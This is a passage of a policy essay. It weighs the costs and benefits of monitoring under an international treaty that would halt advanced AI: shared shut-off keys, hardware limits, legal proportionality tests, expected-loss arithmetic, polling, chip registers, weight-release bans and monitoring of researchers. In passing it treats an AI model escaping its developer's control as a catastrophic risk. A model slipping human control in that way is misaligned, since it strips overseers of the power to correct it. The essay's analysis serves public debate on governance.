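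Voluntary promises can weaken even sooner. Altman pledged employee-level access on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI announced the more limited pilot on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners but thinks OpenAI appears to be backing away from the pledge. A treaty would bind governments more firmly than a pledge binds a company, but no court could reliably force a great power to comply.

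One safeguard is to divide control of the equipment, for example by requiring several keyholders to sign any shut-off order. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an abusive order and a 10 per cent chance of failing to sign a proper one. If there are two keyholders and both must sign, an abusive order succeeds 1 per cent of the time and a proper one 81 per cent. Allowing any three of five to approve an order improves both figures, to about 0.9 and 99 per cent.

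The calculation assumes that the keyholders decide independently. Two agencies that answer to the same president do not, and neither do five countries if one can threaten the other four. Washington and Beijing would be good checks on each other where they disagree, but could still act together against India. Any country subject to the shut-off would therefore want at least one key held by a government with no stake in the dispute. Shared keys also don't protect information that officials have already collected.

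Another safeguard is to build the limits into the hardware. A sensor that measures only electricity cannot read prompts, and nobody can remotely shut off a chip built without that function. A government that wanted broader powers would have to replace the equipment, which would take time and might attract attention. But software updates could add functions to a programmable device, so its designers would have to limit what an update can change.

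A government could also weaken these limits quickly by changing the design of new chips. If a country's computing power doubled every year and its government ordered a more intrusive design for all new chips, then within two years at least three-quarters of that power would come from chips with the new design, without any changes to old chips. Independent inspectors could reveal the change, but only if the government still let them examine new designs.

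The right to withdraw lets a member state leave if others abuse the regime. It does less to protect citizens, who may have most to fear from their own government once the foreign inspectors have left. A treaty could reduce that danger by requiring inspectors to remove or destroy the monitoring equipment when a country leaves. However, an easy exit also helps a government that wants to resume forbidden work, and the MIRI draft prioritises preventing this by setting harsh exit terms.

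None of these safeguards would stop a determined government that controlled its own territory, so it matters how much harm the monitoring system could do without them. A dictator who inherited a register of large data centres could use it to deny chips to a rival company, but would learn almost nothing from it about who opposed the regime. A dictator who inherited software that read everyone's prompts could look for opponents just by changing what it searched for.

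## Weighing catastrophe against abuse of power

Monitoring that would do the least harm in a dictator's hands may also do the least to prevent catastrophe. Governments therefore need a way to compare what a measure prevents with the harm it could do. Human-rights lawyers test whether an intrusion is proportionate to its purpose, while risk analysts compare expected losses. The two methods can give different answers because lawyers consider the people subject to the intrusion, while analysts add everyone's losses together.

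### The proportionality test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 167 states had ratified by 2014, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) explains in *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014) when interference is allowed. It must be based on clear and accessible law, be necessary for a legitimate aim, have some chance of achieving that aim and be the least intrusive option available. The government has to show that the interference meets these conditions.

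British judges use a four-step version, which Lord Reed set out in a passage quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013):

1. The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. The measure must have a rational connection to the aim.
3. No less intrusive measure could achieve the aim without an unacceptable loss of effectiveness.
4. The likely benefit must outweigh the harm to the rights of the people affected.

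In October 2009 the British Treasury ordered financial firms to stop all dealings with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court struck the order down by five votes to four in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The majority found it arbitrary to single out the bank, which posed no greater risk than comparable banks. The court also held, by six to three, that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order. A treaty body that refused AI chips to one company while supplying similar companies would face the same objections.

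All nine judges accepted the four steps but split almost evenly on the result, so the test helps organise a disagreement without necessarily settling it. The third step is especially easy to misuse because, as the American judge Harry Blackmun warned, an imaginative judge can nearly always think of something a little less drastic. A milder alternative therefore counts only if it would work about as well.

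The first step carries the opposite danger, because hardly any aim is more important than preventing human extinction. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court decides on the correct standard of review for proportionality*, the UK Supreme Court has since accepted that a vital national interest may justify measures that advance it less directly. One judge objected that courts abdicate their responsibility if they defer to the government's view of what is fair. This objection is especially strong for AI, because a government could cite the size of the threat to excuse weak evidence that its measure would reduce it.

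Monitoring can fail the test even if nobody misuses the results. OHCHR considers the mere existence of a mass surveillance programme an interference with privacy, because people who know that officials might see their messages may stop speaking freely. Human Rights Watch goes further and calls mass surveillance disproportionate by nature. That is a sound presumption, but it would be hard to defend as an absolute rule if surveillance were the only way to stop a pathogen that could kill billions.

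### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, offer a simpler warning system. They look for three marks of an extraordinary government intervention:

- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that officials expect but nobody has demonstrated.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
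- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure with even one of the three marks is somewhat extraordinary, and each additional mark calls for a stronger justification. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's newest models seems to have had all three. Officials feared attacks that had not happened, the order cut off users who had done nothing wrong, and the government acted without a public process.

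The marks usefully supplement the legal test, particularly the third, because a government can usually avoid it by asking the legislature to approve a measure. The first is less useful for judging measures against extinction, which are all precautionary because they have to be taken before it happens. How the second applies depends on the danger. If terrorists misuse a model, restrictions on its developer burden someone who only made the tool, but if the developer loses control of the model, the developer caused the harm, even if unintentionally.

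### Comparing expected losses

A risk analyst would say that a regime is worth having if

*r* × *p* × *L* > *q* × *M* + *C*

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the regime, *r* is the share of that chance the regime removes, and *L* is the loss from a catastrophe. The regime adds a chance *q* of lasting abuse of power, *M* is the loss from such abuse, and *C* is all other costs.

Suppose, for illustration, that the two losses are equally bad, other costs are negligible, *p* is 10 per cent and *r* is 0.3. The regime then removes 3 percentage points of catastrophic risk (0.3 × 0.1), so it is worth having only if it adds less than 3 points to the chance of lasting abuse.

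A value of 10 per cent for *p* is common. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around that level. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure.

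As dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop, a regime catches a smaller share of the people who could do so, and *r* falls. The table shows how much added risk of abuse would be acceptable at lower values of *r*, again with invented numbers, equal losses and a *p* of 10 per cent.

| Share of the risk prevented (*r*) | Highest acceptable *q* with no other costs | Highest acceptable *q* if other costs equal 1 per cent of *L* |
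|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 points | 4 points |
| 0.3 | 3 points | 2 points |
| 0.1 | 1 point | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 points | −0.5 points |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the regime's burdens would outweigh its benefits even if nobody abused it. Meanwhile, *q* may rise, because governments have to monitor more people to keep up with falling costs. A regime could therefore start out beneficial on balance and become harmful by its fifth year.

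Governments should also apply the inequality to each extension separately. Suppose a regime prevents 30 per cent of the risk and adds 1 point to the chance of abuse, so its benefit exceeds its harm by 2 points. Inspecting home computers as well would raise *r* to 0.32 and the added chance of abuse to 1.5 points. The enlarged regime would still pass, because its benefit would be 3.2 points. But the extension would add only 0.2 points of benefit and 0.5 points of harm, so the government should leave it out.

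Supporters of a halt can also argue that *q* is negative, as Scher and colleagues in effect do when they call the present race the greater authoritarian risk. If a halt cut the chance of lasting tyranny by 2 points, it would be worthwhile even if it prevented no other catastrophe, provided the other losses it caused stayed below 2 per cent of *M*. People who accept this comparison hardly need a high estimate of *p* to favour a halt, and even those who reject it may favour one. In the earlier illustration, a race carried a 3 per cent risk of tyranny and a halt 5 per cent, so *q* is plus 2 points. But the race also carried a 40 per cent risk of loss of control. If tyranny and loss of control were equally bad, the halt would only have to remove a twentieth of that risk to offset the added risk of tyranny.

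This argument works only for rules that restrain the leading developers. Restrictions that keep everyone else from catching up would preserve or increase the leaders' power, so supporters of those restrictions cannot assume that *q* is negative.

### What the calculation leaves out

Extinction is permanent, and a tyranny maintained by AI might be nearly so. Bostrom counts the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, which is a reason to give *L* and *M* similar values. But people disagree about this, and the highest acceptable *q* depends heavily on the answer. In the first example, it would be 30 points if extinction were ten times as bad as tyranny. If the catastrophe were instead a terrible but survivable epidemic, and permanent tyranny were ten times worse, the highest acceptable *q* would be 0.3 points.

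Most abuses would not be permanent. If police harassed researchers or a ministry denied chips to a critic's company, courts or a new government could partly repair the damage. Those harms belong in *C*, and are easy to overlook beside the end of civilisation. Scher and colleagues list other downsides of their agreement, including lost benefits from better AI, leaks of sensitive information, losses to industry and financial markets, and the end of America's technological lead. *C* would be substantial if the halt delayed treatments that could have saved millions of lives.

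The probabilities are also badly disputed, even for dangers that researchers can partly test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Forecasters expected 27 per cent of those with AI to complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2 per cent did, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had just the internet. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

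Before the results came out, the same 77 forecasters had estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The trial with novices used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

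With estimates this uncertain, a government could choose whichever *p* supported the policy it already wanted. It would be more honest to work out how high *p* must be to justify the policy. If a measure would remove a tenth of the risk but add half a percentage point to the chance of equally bad abuse, it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 5 per cent. People who disagree about the exact risk may still agree on whether it is above that level.

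Adding up everyone's losses ignores who bears them. A few thousand researchers might have to submit to interviews so that eight billion people could be slightly safer, and an Indian company might lose its medical model to protect countries that gave India no vote. The law limits such trade-offs. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999), which interprets the right to freedom of movement, states that restrictions must never impair the essence of the right. For example, a government may not stop people from leaving the country merely because they know state secrets, even if only a few people are affected.

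### What the public would accept

Most people want stricter rules for AI, but there is less survey evidence on how much monitoring they would tolerate or whom they would trust to do it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. They preferred, by 12 percentage points, proposals that put safety before innovation.

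Their preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as strong. Americans had no clear preference and Chinese participants favoured national rules, and the MIRI draft agreement depends most on these two countries. Indians preferred international rules, but nobody asked them about rules that the United States and China would control.

Apparent support for a halt can depend on which alternatives a poll offers. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll in which 1,007 likely US voters chose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. It beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17 but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66 per cent to 21. Many voters evidently prefer a milder measure when one is available, much as the third step of the proportionality test requires. The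 same caution applies to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), in which just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 per cent of respondents also agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The question did not specify how the switch would work, so the result is little help in deciding whether officials in Washington or Beijing should be able to turn off other people's chips.

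*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a survey of 1,202 US adults who read arguments on both sides before answering, which may make their answers more informative. It covered AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as in hiring or healthcare. Most respondents found it convincing that forcing companies to disclose how they trained these systems would be government overreach. Even so, 74 per cent favoured disclosure and 78 per cent favoured government audits. The survey also found that 74 per cent wanted a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. That is encouraging for supporters of an AI treaty, though a weapons ban would restrict ordinary researchers and companies much less.

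In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 US adults how important it was that the most capable AI be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent answered six or higher. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who did choose someone, partnerships between countries or between government and business were more popular than the US government alone.

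Americans also appear to distinguish between monitoring companies and monitoring people. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), a poll of 1,976 US adults, found opposition to warrantless surveillance in both parties. But public support cannot replace the legal test, because a majority might readily accept surveillance that affected only a few thousand AI researchers.

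### An international chip register

A register of AI chips is the easiest to justify of the measures in the MIRI draft. It serves a legitimate aim, helps inspectors find places where large training runs could happen, and reveals little about anyone's private life.

The main difficulty is where to set the limit. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would cover many universities and small firms, and a limit of 1,000 would spare most of them. But at ordinary efficiency, 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, so the higher limit would make the ban easy to evade. The same chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Under the third step of the proportionality test, a government that only wanted to track the largest training runs should therefore use the higher limit.

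The register is precautionary and covers owners who have done nothing wrong, but it places only a light burden on them. If legislatures approved it after debate, it would not bypass normal government. A register without new restrictions on sales would also be milder than the chip export controls that Kapoor and Narayanan consider modest.

The list's benefit in the expected-loss calculation is also modest, because a list prevents nothing until someone acts on it. If it helped governments cut a 10 per cent risk by a twentieth, the risk would fall by half a percentage point. That reduction could easily exceed the risk of abuse from the list alone. Remote shut-off would change the answer and should have to pass the test separately, as should any power to deny chips to a particular company.

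### A ban on releasing powerful weights

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. The ban would require little surveillance, since a public release is easy to notice. But it would restrict thousands of developers and millions of users because a few terrorists might misuse such a model, so it clearly has the first two marks of an extraordinary intervention.

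For biology, experts have estimated what the ban might achieve as part of a package. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if developers also had to keep weights private and stop users from bypassing safeguards, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

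The package would therefore cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, or 68 per cent. That equals 850 expected deaths avoided each year if an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, and 85,000 if it would kill ten million.

Not all of this can be credited to the ban. DNA screening works whether or not the weights are public, and if it accounted for most of the effect, a government would struggle to show that the ban was also necessary. But safeguards against misuse work reliably only while the weights are private, so the ban supports another part of the package.

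The United States once considered a similar restriction on information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. A comparable law for AI would punish a developer who meant to help terrorists but would not restrict other releases. It would be much less intrusive, but it would not address a well-meaning developer whose model helped someone start an epidemic.

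The case for a ban is strongest when evaluations have shown a specific biological danger, the ban covers only models that pose it, and governments use the time to improve DNA screening and other defences. The case weakens once a developer elsewhere publishes an equally capable model, because *r* then falls towards zero while the ban continues to protect companies with private models from competition. A permanent ban on all powerful open-weight models would be very hard to justify on either test.

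### Monitoring researchers under a halt

Monitoring researchers is the most intrusive of these measures, but a halt may not last without it, because people can develop many important algorithms on a few chips that no register would cover. Monitoring is therefore rationally connected to the aim of sustaining a halt, but whether it is necessary depends on how much the less intrusive measures achieve.

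Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chip controls and criminal penalties already prevent half of a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that also monitoring researchers would raise that share to 70 per cent. Monitoring would then cut the risk by a further 2 percentage points. If catastrophe and lasting abuse were equally bad and monitoring did no other harm, it could raise the chance of lasting abuse by up to 2 points and still be justified. If the original risk were only 1 per cent, the limit would be 0.2 points. The amount of monitoring someone could accept therefore depends on how likely they think superintelligence is to kill everyone, ranging from almost none if they think the danger is remote to a great deal if they think it is probable.

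The legal test would still require governments to begin inside the companies that do this work, with auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. Employees know that their research is sensitive and could accept checks as a condition of the job. Bostrom similarly suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some biology laboratories. Under a halt, these employees would also be close to the source of the danger, so it is less convincing to say that the burden falls on people with no responsibility for it.

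That defence does not cover a neuroscientist whose field has just been added to the restricted list, or a former AI researcher who now teaches mathematics. Governments should need specific grounds to search such a person's devices or messages. Forbidding researchers to travel merely because of what they know would contradict the UN Human Rights Committee. Some secret projects would escape as a result of these limits, and a government that considered extinction likely would find that very hard to accept.
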